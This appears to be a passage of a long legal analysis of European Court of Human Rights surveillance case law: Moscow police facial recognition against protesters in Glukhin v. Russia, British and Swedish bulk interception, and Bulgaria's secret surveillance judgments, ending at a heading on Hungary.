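The Personal Data Protection Act of 2006 required a person's written consent for the processing of their biometric data, meaning physical characteristics that can identify them. Glukhin had not given consent, but the Act made exceptions for the administration of justice and for cases covered by legislation on defence, security, counterterrorism, transport security, corruption and operational-search activities.

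The other rule concerned those operational-search activities, the covert powers in the 1995 Act that also governs wiretaps. The Act lets agencies use them after learning of an "offence". On 14 July 1998 the Constitutional Court ruled that this meant a criminal offence, and that officers must stop at once if the matter turned out not to be a crime. Glukhin's offence was administrative, meaning a minor breach punishable by a fine, community service or a short period of arrest.

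On 2 September, after the police had charged Glukhin with the administrative offence, the unit's acting head still cited the 1995 Act in a request for recordings from 22 cameras at another station. He wrote that the inquiry aimed to combat extremism at approved mass events, although Glukhin had demonstrated alone and without approval. When Glukhin raised the limits of the 1995 Act on appeal, the Moscow City Court replied that the police had collected the evidence in accordance with the Police Act, which, unlike the 1995 Act, covers administrative offences. The court did not answer his objection to the covert search. The European Court of Human Rights later agreed with him that the 1995 Act could not be the legal basis for what the police did.

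It is less clear whether the police broke the consent rule. The Strasbourg judges thought the rule's exception for the administration of justice appeared to allow facial recognition in connection with any judicial proceedings, since the government had offered no narrower interpretation. *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), a report by the independent Russian human rights media project OVD-Info, argues that only courts administer justice, so the exception cannot cover a police search. If OVD-Info is right, the police ignored a safeguard, whereas on the Strasbourg reading they used an exception so broad that little of the safeguard remained.

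The Constitutional Court also weakened the 1998 ruling in 2020, when it said that a covert operation is not unlawful, nor its results inadmissible, merely because it uncovers an administrative offence instead of a crime. That case concerned a test purchase, in which an officer poses as a customer. OVD-Info points out that the police at least suspect a crime when they begin such an operation, whereas the protest cases it examined showed no sign of one from the start.

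### What the police left out of the files

OVD-Info studied how police found protesters, using case files, court rulings and the accounts of people who sought its help. It counted at least 454 detentions in 2021 that took place after a protest had ended. Of these, 363 followed a rally on 21 April in support of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Moscow police had mostly left that rally alone, but in the following days they went to people's homes, workplaces and university classes. They found Artem Pugachev, a student, in his dormitory, and a court sentenced him to ten days' arrest. He told OVD-Info that he would support protests only morally or financially for the near future.

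Officers often told people that they had been found through the cameras, but seldom put this in writing. In the case files, officers usually either attributed the identification to operational-search activities, as in Glukhin's case, or stated that they had "identified" the person in the video, without saying how.

OVD-Info found some exceptions. Six rulings from 2021 mentioned facial recognition, four of them because the defence had raised it. A few files included a similarity score, such as 77.87 per cent for the activist Dmitry Ivanov, whom the software matched even though he was wearing a medical mask. One police report stated that the metro's "Face Control" system had identified Vladimir Zalishchak, a municipal deputy, at a station entrance. These cases are too few to change the general finding, but they show that leaving facial recognition out of the record was a habit rather than a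 strict rule.

OVD-Info suspects that officers say little because they doubt the law allows them to use facial recognition for administrative offences. This is plausible, but the files would look the same if officers wanted to hide what the system can do.

The omission makes a legal challenge very difficult, because a defence lawyer who wants to exclude an unlawful face search must first show that it took place. The judge typically sees a still from a street camera next to a passport photograph and can decide whether they look alike, but cannot examine who ordered the search, which database the police used, how many other people the software suggested, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The rules for crimes are stricter, so on paper a suspected burglar has a better chance of learning about a face search than someone who carried a placard. The Blavatnik School of Government's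 *Russia* (2026), a survey of AI in Russian criminal justice, notes that the Criminal Procedure Code requires investigators to announce the technical means they use in an investigative step and record them in the protocol.

Some judges objected to gaps in the police files. Among the cases from January to 20 July 2021 that showed signs of facial recognition, OVD-Info found six that a court had closed and ten that courts had returned to the police. One judge at Moscow's Perovsky District Court wrote that the video showed only passers-by on a pavement, and that the file did not explain how the police had identified any of them. But a single judge in another district closed all six cases on one day, and the police could correct the returned files and try again. According to OVD-Info, the judges cited errors in the paperwork, weak proof of identity, the absence of an offence or an expired deadline,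 and none said that the police had no right to run the search.

Moscow's central video archive logs who has viewed or copied recordings, unlike the wiretapping equipment in *Zakharov*. It also limits how long recordings are kept, normally to five days for courtyards and entrances to residential buildings and thirty for crowded places. Despite these rules, Anna Kuznetsova used the darknet in 2020 to buy a report on her own movements. She supplied her photograph and received a list of sightings from 79 cameras. Two police officers pleaded guilty, and a court fined one 10,000 roubles and the other 20,000, the same amount as Glukhin, before closing the case. The state will sometimes punish officers who sell access, as it did here, but that is different from restricting the searches it wants them to make.

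### Why Moscow's courts accepted the searches

Courts gave several answers to defendants who raised facial recognition. A lower court had fined Andrei Petrukhin over the Navalny rally, and in May 2021 the Moscow City Court upheld the use of facial recognition against him, finding that the software did not process personal data. The court reasoned that the city's Department of Information Technologies, which runs the cameras and the matching software, only compares two pictures and never receives a name, while a police officer makes the identification.

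This is a strange reading of the 2006 Act, which defines biometric data by its use in identifying people. Roskomnadzor, the state regulator for personal data, had explained that a photograph becomes biometric data once somebody processes it to establish a person's identity. The division of work was also less strict than the court described. In at least one case, an officer from the police Centre for Combating Extremism testified that the department had sent him footage from 21 April and a list of potential protesters.

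The Moscow City Court also held that the cameras monitor territory, not people. Other rulings relied on the public interest. The Savelovsky District Court found that the technology fully complied with the law because it helped protect public order, and Tatyana Potyaeva, Moscow's human rights commissioner, took a similar view.

Petrukhin's case is fairly direct evidence of legitimation. The software suggests a match and an officer confirms it, which resembles a safeguard against machine error, and the court gave this as a reason for accepting the system. The court might have found another reason otherwise, but this one came from how the system was organised. The consent rule and the 1998 ruling did not have this effect, since judges who wanted to approve the searches had to explain both away.

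### The judgment of 4 July 2023

Glukhin applied to the European Court of Human Rights in January 2020. The Russian government stopped communicating with the Court about his case in March 2022, but the Court still had jurisdiction because the events took place before Russia left the Convention.

Glukhin had no document proving that the police had used facial recognition, and Russian law did not require them to record such searches or tell anyone about them. When the European Court of Human Rights asked the government whether the police had used it, the government neither admitted nor denied it. The Court noted that the police had identified a stranger from pictures in less than two days, that they had offered no other explanation, and that OVD-Info had described many similar cases. The government also defended its actions by citing a 2017 decree on metro security, which provides for cameras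 that identify "target persons". On this basis, the Court accepted that the police had used the technology twice, first to identify Glukhin from the Telegram pictures and then, live, to find him in the metro.

The Court in Strasbourg accepted a lower standard of proof from Glukhin because of the missing record, which had protected the police in Moscow. Dzehtsiarou (2024), in *Human rights limitations to face recognition technology*, links this lower standard to *Zakharov*, where the Court had also declined to demand evidence that only the state could have.

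The seven judges held unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's freedom of expression under Article 10 and his right to private life under Article 8. They awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 for costs.

On Article 8, the judges accepted that the Police Act, the Code of Administrative Offences and the metro decree gave the measures some basis in law, but they had "strong doubts" about the quality of that law. It did not limit the situations or purposes for which police could use facial recognition, or the people they could target. The government had also not pointed to any procedure for authorising searches, any supervision or any remedy. Russia had relied heavily on its warrants and prosecutors in *Zakharov*, but here it had no comparable safeguards to cite, so it simply argued that the measures were lawful.

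The Court set those doubts aside, assumed that the police were pursuing the legitimate aim of preventing crime, and asked whether the measures were necessary in a democratic society. It called facial recognition particularly intrusive and said that live use required the highest level of justification. The data needed extra protection because it revealed Glukhin's political opinions. His offence was minor, and nobody had accused him of violence, damage or blocking traffic. The Court found no "pressing social need" for either use of the technology. It concluded that using it against someone exercising his freedom of expression was "incompatible with the ideals and values" of a democracy under the rule of law.

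### Would a better statute have made it lawful?

Lawyers disagree about what the judgment allows. Cocito (2024) reads it to mean that blanket use of facial recognition on protesters violates their rights unless detailed rules and adequate safeguards are in place. On that reading, the judgment would be a list of things for a government to add to its statute. Zalnieriute (2023) accuses the Court of "procedural fetishism" for this reason, arguing that it implicitly endorses the technology as long as the procedures are good enough.

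The text of the judgment offers some support for this reading. The Court called detailed rules and strong safeguards essential, and it expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition could be justified in general. It also acknowledged that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez write in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights* that the judgment "seems to swing between different positions".

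Part of the disagreement comes from overstating one finding. Cocito reports that Russian law failed the test of legal quality, as do Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, but the Court only expressed doubts about this and went on to rule on necessity. *The Data Brief*, a newsletter by barristers at 5 Essex, rightly treats the missing safeguards and the lack of a pressing social need as separate points.

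Even if Russia had required a judge's approval for each face search, deleted the images after a month and appointed an independent inspector, Glukhin would still have been a peaceful protester, and the search would still have revealed his politics. The Court's main reasons for finding the measures unnecessary would therefore still have applied. The wording of the law played some part, because the Court also noted that Russia allowed biometric searches for any offence, however minor. But a better procedure alone seems very unlikely to have changed the Court's conclusion.

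The ruling does not ban identifying protesters. The Court quoted the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights' recommendation that states never use facial recognition on peaceful participants in an assembly, but it did not adopt the recommendation as a rule. A government could still argue that its protesters had done something worse than fail to notify the authorities. This is already a practical question in Hungary, where a 2025 law let police use facial recognition on people at banned marches.

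A compromise statute that allowed face searches only for serious crimes would depend on what the state chose to call a serious crime. Kotov was facing five years in prison for the same kind of conduct that Glukhin was fined for. According to OVD-Info, if three administrative rulings over protests take effect against a person within six months, the next protest can lead to a criminal case under Article 212.1. The six-month limit applies to when the rulings take effect, not when the protests happened, so the police could turn a fourth protest into a crime by bringing old cases late. The 1998 ruling would then no longer prevent a covert search.

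Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez also raise an objection that applies to live facial recognition in any country. A law can specify whom the police may look for, but the cameras must scan every passer-by to find that person. This is true, but limiting the watchlist would still matter a great deal to people the police would otherwise arrest.

Dzehtsiarou lists conditions under which the Court might accept the technology: a proper regulatory framework, selective use and a grave crime such as terrorism. He also asks whether it would take "a more democratic state than Russia", and calls his analysis mostly speculative. If the Court continues to examine how rules work in practice, as it did in *Zakharov*, it could accept a statute in one country and reject the same statute in another.

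### Sfera and its watchlists

In September 2017 Moscow had about 3,000 cameras with live facial recognition. By September 2020 the city had fitted it to all of its roughly 175,000 cameras, and by 2022 there were more than 220,000. The metro has a separate system, Sfera, which according to the Blavatnik School of Government flags people, including journalists, for detention.

The effect of such a system depends largely on its watchlist. In a 2021 ruling, the Moscow City Court said that police used the city's video analytics to find people on the federal wanted list, people under administrative supervision, and people a court had banned from mass events. Glukhin did not clearly fit any of these groups. The government told the Strasbourg Court that he was not on any list of wanted persons, but *European Court of Human Rights*, a statement by ARTICLE 19, the free-expression group that intervened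 in the case, reports that the police told him he was. Zalishchak's file described him as someone the metro system was monitoring for having broken the rules on public events, so there was evidently a list for that purpose as well.

Police have also detained people before protests to keep them from attending. Rights monitors counted 141 such preventive detentions in 2022. A proportionality test is hard to apply to them because the person has not yet done anything whose seriousness a judge could weigh against the intrusion.

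In October 2025 the system was reportedly used to detain men who were contesting their conscription. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* cites Oleg Filatchev, head of the rights group Civil Alliance of Russia. He said police had detained a 19-year-old client in the metro and taken him to a conscription centre, where about twenty others were reportedly in the same position. By his account, when a man challenges his draft order in court, the enlistment office flags him in government databases as if he were a draft dodger, and the cameras then identify him. This account comes from a single group, and its head was representing one of the men. If it is accurate, these men were put on the watchlist because they went to court, which ought to protect citizens against unlawful orders.

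The authorities present Sfera as a success against crime. In August 2026 Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said that it operated in 60 regions and had led to the detention of more than 30,000 people on the federal wanted list in a year, according to *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*, a report on the state broadcaster's site, Vesti.ru. Sobyanin, who was heading the ruling party's election list, gave no breakdown by offence, though many of the 30,000 may well have been wanted for serious crimes. He argued for the system by citing these detentions and falling rates of car theft and burglary, and did not mention safeguards. Any public support his argument won would therefore be poor evidence that safeguards persuade people.

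The European Union has sanctioned NtechLab, the Russian company that supplies facial recognition for Moscow's cameras, over the use of its technology in human rights violations.

### New laws that leave the police out

Since Glukhin's arrest in 2019, Russia has passed two laws that might have limited how the police use facial recognition. One is the 2022 law on biometric data, but the security exemption that Sania and colleagues describe covers the police, so the law's limits do not apply when officers search for a protester's face.

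The second is Law No. 243-FZ, which Russia adopted on 26 July 2026 as its first framework law on AI. Most of it took effect on 1 September. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, it focuses on large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters and on supporting Russian developers. It leaves state security, operational-search activities, public order and several related fields to special rules, which parliament may make in other statutes or the president by decree, and it sets no rules of its own for police facial recognition. That wording does not require either of them to make special rules, and a decree would not need a parliamentary vote.

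Both laws contain plain exemptions. The 1998 ruling is the clearest example of an empty safeguard in the Moscow cases, since it covered Glukhin's situation exactly and neither the police nor the Russian courts applied it. Yet there is no sign that it made the surveillance more acceptable to anyone. The government did not boast of it in Strasbourg, though it had boasted of the Constitutional Court's instructions on wiretaps. This suggests that an unenforced safeguard does not automatically legitimise surveillance. Prior authorisation, a duty to record face searches and notice to the person concerned were neither exemptions nor empty safeguards, because Russian law did not provide for them in these cases.

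The courts could still revive the 1998 ruling. In May 2026 the Supreme Court announced a nationwide review of how judges handle AI, including offences recorded through video analytics and facial recognition. It will then issue clarifications to the lower courts. In 2022 OVD-Info proposed that the Supreme Court use such guidance to make judges follow the Constitutional Court and exclude evidence from covert searches in administrative cases.

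## Bulk interception in Britain and Sweden

On 25 May 2021 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled that two established democracies had also violated Article 8. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* and *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden* both concerned bulk interception, in which an agency collects large volumes of communications without naming targets first, then searches them. Both countries' safeguards restrained their agencies far more than Russia's did, but the Court found that they still fell short. In explaining why, it listed what a law on bulk interception must contain, and any government can copy that list.

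Sixteen applicants, mostly campaign groups from several countries, brought the British case to the European Court of Human Rights after Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, leaked secret documents in 2013. The documents indicated that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was storing huge volumes of data from internet cables. In the Swedish case, Centrum för Rättvisa, a non-profit that represents people in rights cases, challenged the law under which Sweden's signals agency, the National Defence Radio Establishment, intercepts cross-border communications.

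### From the cable to the analyst

An email travels as small packets of data, which may take different routes through undersea cables. Each cable can carry several channels, known as bearers, of which the global internet has about 100,000. In its judgment on the British system, the European Court of Human Rights divides bulk interception into four stages. First, the agency collects the traffic on chosen bearers and keeps it for a time. It then searches the collection, mostly automatically, using search terms known as selectors. Analysts examine the matches. Finally, the agency keeps the results, uses them in reports and may share them with other states.

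GCHQ compared the traffic on a very small percentage of bearers with "strong selectors", such as email addresses, which identify a known target, and discarded whatever did not match. It also ran complex queries on an even smaller number of bearers to find threats it did not yet know about, holding the traffic for a few days while it did so. Analysts could open only the items on the resulting index.

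The Court considered that the intrusion grows with each stage. It did not regard the initial collection, followed by the immediate discarding of part of the material, as a particularly significant interference. Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak disagreed in a joint opinion. They pointed out that the state holds everyone's messages from the start, that nobody outside the agency knows how it decides what to discard, and that people who suspect this may change how they behave.

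The Court was stricter about communications data, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. It rejected the argument that such data is necessarily less sensitive than the messages, because in bulk it can reveal a person's movements and social circle. GCHQ could store this data for several months, and its analysts might run thousands of queries a week about people in the United Kingdom.

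### The eight criteria

For targeted wiretaps, the Court had long required the law to define which offences could justify a tap and which categories of people could be tapped. It decided that these requirements did not readily fit bulk interception, which is meant to discover unknown threats. For the same reason, it did not require reasonable suspicion against an individual, which it had required in *Zakharov*.

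Instead, it required "end-to-end safeguards". The state must assess at every stage whether what it is doing is necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, must approve the operation at the outset, knowing its purpose, the bearers and at least the categories of selectors. If a selector points to an identifiable person, the agency must record why it needs that selector, and someone must check the reasoning internally before analysts use the selector. An independent authority must supervise the whole process, and people must have access to independent review afterwards.

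The Court then examines whether the country's law clearly defines eight matters. It reached these results:

| What the law must define | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for interception | Broad, so other safeguards had to compensate | Clear, with eight listed purposes |
| When someone's communications may be intercepted | Clear enough | Clear enough |
| How approval works | Defective: a minister approved, without seeing the categories of selectors | Accepted: a special court approves |
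| How staff select, examine and use material | Partly defective: no prior check on selectors for identifiable people, and vague certificates | Accepted |
| Precautions when sharing material | Accepted | Defective: no duty to consider privacy |
| Time limits, storage and destruction | Accepted | Mostly accepted, with a gap in the rules on destruction |
| Independent supervision | Accepted | Accepted |
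| Independent review afterwards | Accepted | Defective: no reasoned decisions, and a possible conflict of interest |

### A minister's signature and an unexplained reply

In Britain the Secretary of State, a government minister, issued the warrants. Agency officials reviewed each application first, which the Court called valuable, but they were not independent either. Analysts had to record why each new selector was necessary and proportionate, and inspectors could read their reasons later. The minister also signed a certificate limiting what analysts could examine, but its terms could be as general as "material providing intelligence on terrorism".

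The judges found unanimously that this violated Article 8. As Voorhoof (2021) explains, the British rules also violated journalists' right to protect their sources. The Court now requires a judge or another independent body to approve any selector that an agency knows is connected to a journalist.

In 2016 British ministers issued 3,007 interception warrants of all kinds and refused five requests. Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, the Portuguese judge, took this as proof that ministers were there "just to rubber-stamp the requests". They refused a smaller share of requests than Russian judges did in any year from 2009 to 2013. But government lawyers and staff had already checked the British requests, and inspectors read 970 of the warrants that year.

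Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Court approves each mission in advance, a safeguard that Britain lacked. The court first hears from a privacy representative, who acts in the public interest but not for any affected individual. A separate Inspectorate can order the agency to stop collecting data or to destroy what it has collected. The Inspectorate carried out 102 inspections in eight years. In 2011 it suggested changes to the agency's rules on destroying data, and the agency made them that year.

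The European Court of Human Rights still found a violation, by fifteen votes to two. Swedish law let the agency send intelligence abroad without considering the harm to anyone's privacy or checking how the recipient would protect the material. The law also had no general rule on destroying material that contained no personal data. The Inspectorate told complainants only that it had investigated, and it might have been judging its own supervision of the interception. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about secret surveillance and publishes its legal rulings, and the Court cited it as evidence that a state can review secret interception without endangering security.

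### What the Court accepted

In both judgments, the Court accepted bulk interception in principle, holding that states may use it against serious external threats if they have adequate safeguards. In the British case, it relied partly on the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who had read a great deal of secret material and concluded that no alternative, such as informers or targeted interception, could replace bulk interception. The Court stated much the same conclusion in the Swedish case, without limiting it to one country.

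The European Court of Human Rights also accepted Britain's arrangements for obtaining intercepted material from the United States, by twelve votes to five, according to its press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021). Pinto de Albuquerque gave the example of two Londoners whose messages pass through an American server. GCHQ needs independent approval to intercept a message at the British end of the cable, but not to receive a copy that the American agency intercepted at the other end. The majority thought other rules, including a ban on deliberately circumventing British law, gave enough protection. The dissenters replied that such a ban is a safeguard only if somebody can enforce it.

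### Regulating a power without judging the need for it

Critics mainly object that the Court examined how states should run bulk interception but hardly considered whether they should use it. ECHR Blog's *Guest Post on Big Brother Watch and Others v UK* (2021) calls the result a "Pyrrhic victory", because the applicants defeated one British system while the Court approved the practice in principle. It quotes Marko Milanovic, who saw a "permanent normalisation of mass surveillance". Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother’s Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) draws a similar conclusion about the Swedish case.

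The Court's method helps explain this. In cases about secret surveillance laws, it considers legality and necessity together, so a detailed law with good safeguards does much to show that the surveillance is necessary. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises this joint analysis as too deferential to governments. In *Glukhin* two years later, the Court considered necessity on its own and found no pressing social need to identify a peaceful protester. It could do so because it knew whom the police had searched for and why, whereas the applicants in the bulk interception cases were challenging whole systems they could not see.

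In *Procedural Fetishism and Mass Surveillance under the ECHR* (Verfassungsblog, 2021), Monika Zalnieriute argues that the Court assumes procedural safeguards are effective and leaves the legality of the surveillance itself largely unexamined. She later criticised *Glukhin* on the same ground.

Pinto de Albuquerque went furthest in his opinion annexed to the British judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. He objected that the Court had decided without knowing how many bearers GCHQ tapped, how it chose them or how precise its selectors were. He noted that, according to the Court's research, 23 European states prohibited untargeted bulk interception explicitly or implicitly, and only seven practised it. He would have allowed an agency to search only for the communications of identified people, with a judge's approval and reasonable suspicion against each of them, and he wrote that accepting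 anything wider had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe".

The number of states that prohibit bulk interception is relevant, but it does not show that they can detect the same threats without it, since some may lack the cables or the money, or may rely on allies. Pinto de Albuquerque's complaint about evidence is stronger. The Court relied partly on a reviewer, whose secret sources it had not seen, when it accepted that the power was vital. That reviewer had examined British operations, so his conclusion only weakly supports another government's claim that it needs the same power.

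Governments could also easily exploit the Court's distinction between domestic and foreign surveillance. Watt (2021) argues in *Much Ado About Mass Surveillance* that the judgment entrenches a stricter standard for targeted domestic surveillance than for bulk interception of foreign communications. But British law defined "external" communications broadly enough to include some web browsing and social media use by people in Britain. A government could therefore describe a system as foreign intelligence even if it mostly monitors the government's own citizens.

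Pinto de Albuquerque argued that the British distinction between internal and external communications served only to legitimise the system "in the eyes of the British public", by giving people in Britain the illusion that the state would spare them. He showed that the exceptions were wide, but he offered no evidence of what the public believed. The majority found that the distinction had some practical effect, because GCHQ had to choose the bearers most likely to carry external traffic.

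### Strength in one place, weakness in another

The Court makes a "global assessment" of each system, which allows a strong safeguard to offset a weak one. Britain could authorise interception on broad grounds, for example, if the rest of the system was sound enough "to compensate for this weakness". Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak thought this made every safeguard less important. In their view, a state that lacks any one of the minimum safeguards should lose the case, however good the rest of its system is. Zalnieriute asks whether the eight criteria are mandatory and cumulative or "semi-optional", and finds no answer in the judgment.

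The judgments give some support to this criticism. In the Swedish case, good supervision made up for the lack of a rule that officials must end an operation they no longer need. It also made up for the fact that only internal instructions, not the law, required the agency to keep detailed logs. Supervision seems a poor substitute for a legal duty to keep logs, because missing logs were a central reason why nobody could detect unlawful taps in Russia. The Court did say that the law should contain this duty, but it saw no reason to think that the Swedish agency was not keeping logs.

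Neither country could offset its main defects, however. The Court praised Britain's inspectors and tribunal but held that they could not counterbalance the lack of independent approval. It is unclear whether better inspectors could have done so. The Court called independent approval a "fundamental" safeguard, which suggests they could not, but its reference to counterbalancing leaves the possibility open.

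### What the list achieved

The applicants saw the judgments much more favourably than the academic critics did. Centrum för Rättvisa called the Swedish ruling a landmark victory in a statement on its website, and Big Brother Watch stressed in *UK mass surveillance found unlawful by Europe’s highest human rights court* (2021) that British practices had been unlawful. The Swedish result supports their view, although both organisations had fought the cases for years and had reason to present the outcome as a success. In 2018 a smaller chamber of the Court had found no violation in Sweden because it held that supervision made up for the weak rules on sharing intelligence. The Grand Chamber examined the same rules more strictly and reached the opposite result.

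The list also let applicants challenge a system without knowing whether anyone had read their messages. They could compare the law with each item and ask the government to explain the gaps. A challenge to bulk interception itself would probably have failed, since nearly all the judges accepted it in principle.

The litigation's effect on the law is harder to judge. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which replaced the statute at issue and introduced approval by a judge, preceded both Strasbourg rulings in the case. Clearer effects followed the chamber's ruling against Britain in 2018. The government amended its code of practice to give more protection to journalists' material, and GCHQ changed its systems to flag cases in which an analyst wanted to search communications data for someone believed to be in Britain. Earlier, proceedings before the British tribunal had led the agencies to disclose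 part of their secret rules on obtaining foreign material, and the government then added the disclosed rules to the public code.

### The same list without independent courts

An authoritarian government that wanted to meet the criteria without restraining its intelligence service could start with the requirement for approval, by copying Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Court. The European Court of Human Rights had no doubt that this court was independent, because its president and vice-presidents were permanent judges, its members served fixed four-year terms, no other authority could interfere in its decisions, and those decisions were binding.

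An authoritarian parliament could quickly enact all of this. The government appoints the court's members in Sweden too. Where the government also controls judges' careers, it could use the end of a four-year term to replace anyone who refuses too many requests. The Swedish court has never held a public hearing and its decisions are confidential, so outsiders would struggle to tell a careful court from an obedient one. A lawyer loyal to the government could serve as the privacy representative.

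A Turkish case shows that a judge's approval can provide little protection. Pinto de Albuquerque cites *Mustafa Sezgin Tanrıkulu v. Turkey* (2017), in which a Turkish court had allowed the interception of anyone's communications anywhere in the country to prevent terrorist crimes. He also lists Turkey among the states that prohibit untargeted bulk interception. Turkey therefore had both a prohibition and court oversight on paper, but neither prevented the order.

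Supervision would be harder to imitate. In Sweden the parliamentary parties propose candidates for the Inspectorate's board, and a current or former judge chairs it. Where a ruling party and its allies hold nearly every seat in parliament, the same procedure would produce a board of loyalists. That board could still carry out a hundred inspections and publish an annual report listing many minor corrections.

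Formal independence is also a poor guide in democracies. The prime minister appointed Britain's Interception of Communications Commissioner and, according to Pinto de Albuquerque, could dismiss him at any moment. A minister provided his staff, and the job was part-time. This looks weaker on paper than the Swedish arrangement, or an authoritarian copy of it, but the Court found the Commissioner independent and effective. It did so partly because his inspectors examined warrants in detail, interviewed analysts and required agencies to report back within two months. Pinto de Albuquerque was unconvinced, noting that the Commissioner had failed to discover unlawful surveillance of Amnesty International.

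Review after the event would probably be the riskiest safeguard for an authoritarian government to copy. Anyone who suspects surveillance can complain to the British tribunal without proof. The tribunal can demand secret documents, cancel warrants, order the destruction of records and award compensation. An authoritarian state could give a tribunal all these powers and rely on people being too frightened to complain. But if the tribunal had to publish reasoned decisions, lawyers could compare them and notice that complaints by opposition politicians always failed. The government could reduce this risk by having the tribunal tell complainants only that it had investigated, as the Swedish Inspectorate did. The Court objected to that kind of reply, which rules out one of the easier ways to fake a remedy.

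A government without independent courts could therefore meet the listed requirements on paper, though some would mean giving up more than others. It is less clear that such a government could also satisfy the judges in Strasbourg, who focus primarily on the legal framework but also consider how the system operates and whether there is evidence of abuse. In *Zakharov*, that approach revealed the weakness of Russia's warrants.

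The Swedish judgment shows where this check is weaker. The Court did not know how the Foreign Intelligence Court handled selectors for identifiable people, and it had too little information about how the agency applied the rules on destroying data. It counted these gaps against Sweden when it assessed the system of after-the-fact review, but it still accepted the approval procedure. Sweden had earned some trust through its inspections and audits. An authoritarian government could try to earn the same trust by publishing convincing inspections of routine work and keeping its political operations secret. A foreign ministry or an equipment supplier would be easier to satisfy than the Court, because it could check only the list.

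### Borrowing the argument

Pinto de Albuquerque predicted that "zealous secret services" in some parts of Europe would take advantage of the Court's loose standards, and that innocent people would suffer as a result. Zalnieriute expected the British judgment to strengthen governments and police in negotiations over new privacy laws. Both made these forecasts in 2021, as the Court ruled or within days of it. Neither named an authoritarian government that had cited British or Swedish law to defend its own.

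The closest documented example is Russia's failed argument in *Zakharov*, six years earlier, that the Court's reasoning about Bulgaria did not apply to a country with proper safeguards. This shows that an authoritarian government may borrow European case law to defend itself before a European court, but not how common the practice is or whether British or Swedish law has helped such a government persuade anyone.

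A Russian official could truthfully say that British ministers had refused a smaller share of interception requests than Russian judges, and that the European Court of Human Rights had accepted bulk interception in principle. To rebut him, a listener would need to know that British inspectors could examine the agency's records, while Russia forbade its interception equipment from keeping any.

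## Surveillance oversight in Bulgaria and Hungary

When the Court ruled on Bulgaria's surveillance law in 2007, the law required a judge to approve secret surveillance, so Russia's claim in *Zakharov* that Bulgaria had no safeguards against unlawful interception was inaccurate. The main problem was that no independent body checked what the agencies did after a judge gave approval.

Bulgaria and Hungary belong to both the Council of Europe and the European Union, so the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice can rule against their laws. Neither country has a strong record at home. eucrim's *Hungary* (2026) reports that they shared last place among EU members in Transparency International's February 2026 corruption index. Hungary was also a hybrid regime under Viktor Orbán, who governed from 2010 until voters removed his party in April 2026.

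### Bulgaria's two judgments

In the first Bulgarian case, *Association for European Integration and Human Rights and Ekimdzhiev v. Bulgaria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the rules on approving surveillance gave substantial protection if officials followed them. Police had to explain in writing why they needed surveillance, and the president of a court had to agree. But once surveillance was approved, the interior minister was in overall control, no outside body inspected the agencies, and nobody notified the people who were monitored.

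Prosecutors counted more than 10,000 warrants in 1999 and 2000, of which fewer than 300 produced evidence used in court. The Court took this as a sign of overuse. The figure is suggestive, though some surveillance aims to prevent a crime and never produces evidence for a trial.

Bulgaria changed its surveillance laws in response to the judgment. In December 2008 parliament created a National Bureau to supervise secret surveillance, then replaced it with a parliamentary subcommittee within a year. A 2009 amendment let people claim damages for unlawful surveillance. In 2013 parliament re-created the bureau and moved the technical work of surveillance from the interior ministry to a separate agency.

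Ekimdzhiev then returned to Strasbourg with another lawyer and two NGOs. The Court's *Information Note on the Court's case-law 258* (2022) records that they did not allege that anyone had watched them. Under *Zakharov*, they would have had to show that they were personally at risk if Bulgaria had offered an effective remedy. The new claim for damages could therefore have helped the government avoid a review of the whole system, but the judges found it too limited. On 11 January 2022, in *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), the Court again found violations of Article 8.

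| Safeguard | In the 2007 judgment | In the 2022 judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a judge | Substantial protection on paper | Did not ensure in practice that surveillance was necessary |
| Supervision | No independent body | A National Bureau without enough independence, competence or power |
| Notice to the person | None | Too narrow, since the Bureau informed only people it found to have been watched unlawfully |
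| Remedy | None that worked | A claim for damages, closed to organisations and unavailable in some situations |
| Handling of material | Few rules | Gaps in the law, and internal rules that the public could not read |

The Court viewed Bulgarian judges' approval of surveillance less favourably in 2022 than in 2007, although the basic requirement for approval had hardly changed. In 2007 it relied mostly on the text of the statute, but by 2022 it had evidence of how judges applied it. The Court found that they often approved requests without proper reasons, or with general phrases that could have fitted any case.

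The Court reached a similar result on the communications data that phone and internet companies had to keep. Bulgaria had rewritten these rules after its Constitutional Court examined them in 2015, following a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. In *Ekimdzhiev and others v. Bulgaria*, the Strasbourg judges called the laws "significantly improved" but held that, "as applied in practice", they still fell short. Statewatch's *Bulgaria secret surveillance data could be used for nefarious purposes* reproduces a press release containing the Strasbourg court's warning that surveillance data could be misused under such weak safeguards.

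The Bulgarian reforms were more than symbolic, at least in their effect on the law. A bureau with some access to the files is better than no bureau, and people it identified as victims of unlawful surveillance could sue. But each new safeguard depended on others that remained weak. For instance, a person could hardly claim damages without learning of the surveillance, and the Bureau told only people whose surveillance it had already found unlawful.

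The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers closed its supervision of the first judgment in September 2023, sixteen years after the ruling, with *Resolution CM/ResDH(2023)258* (2023). The closure did not mean that Bulgaria had solved the problem, because the second judgment was by then under separate supervision. The Bulgarian government's *Action Plan* (2022) for that judgment acknowledges that the case concerns insufficient safeguards against abuse.

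### A minister's approval in Hungary

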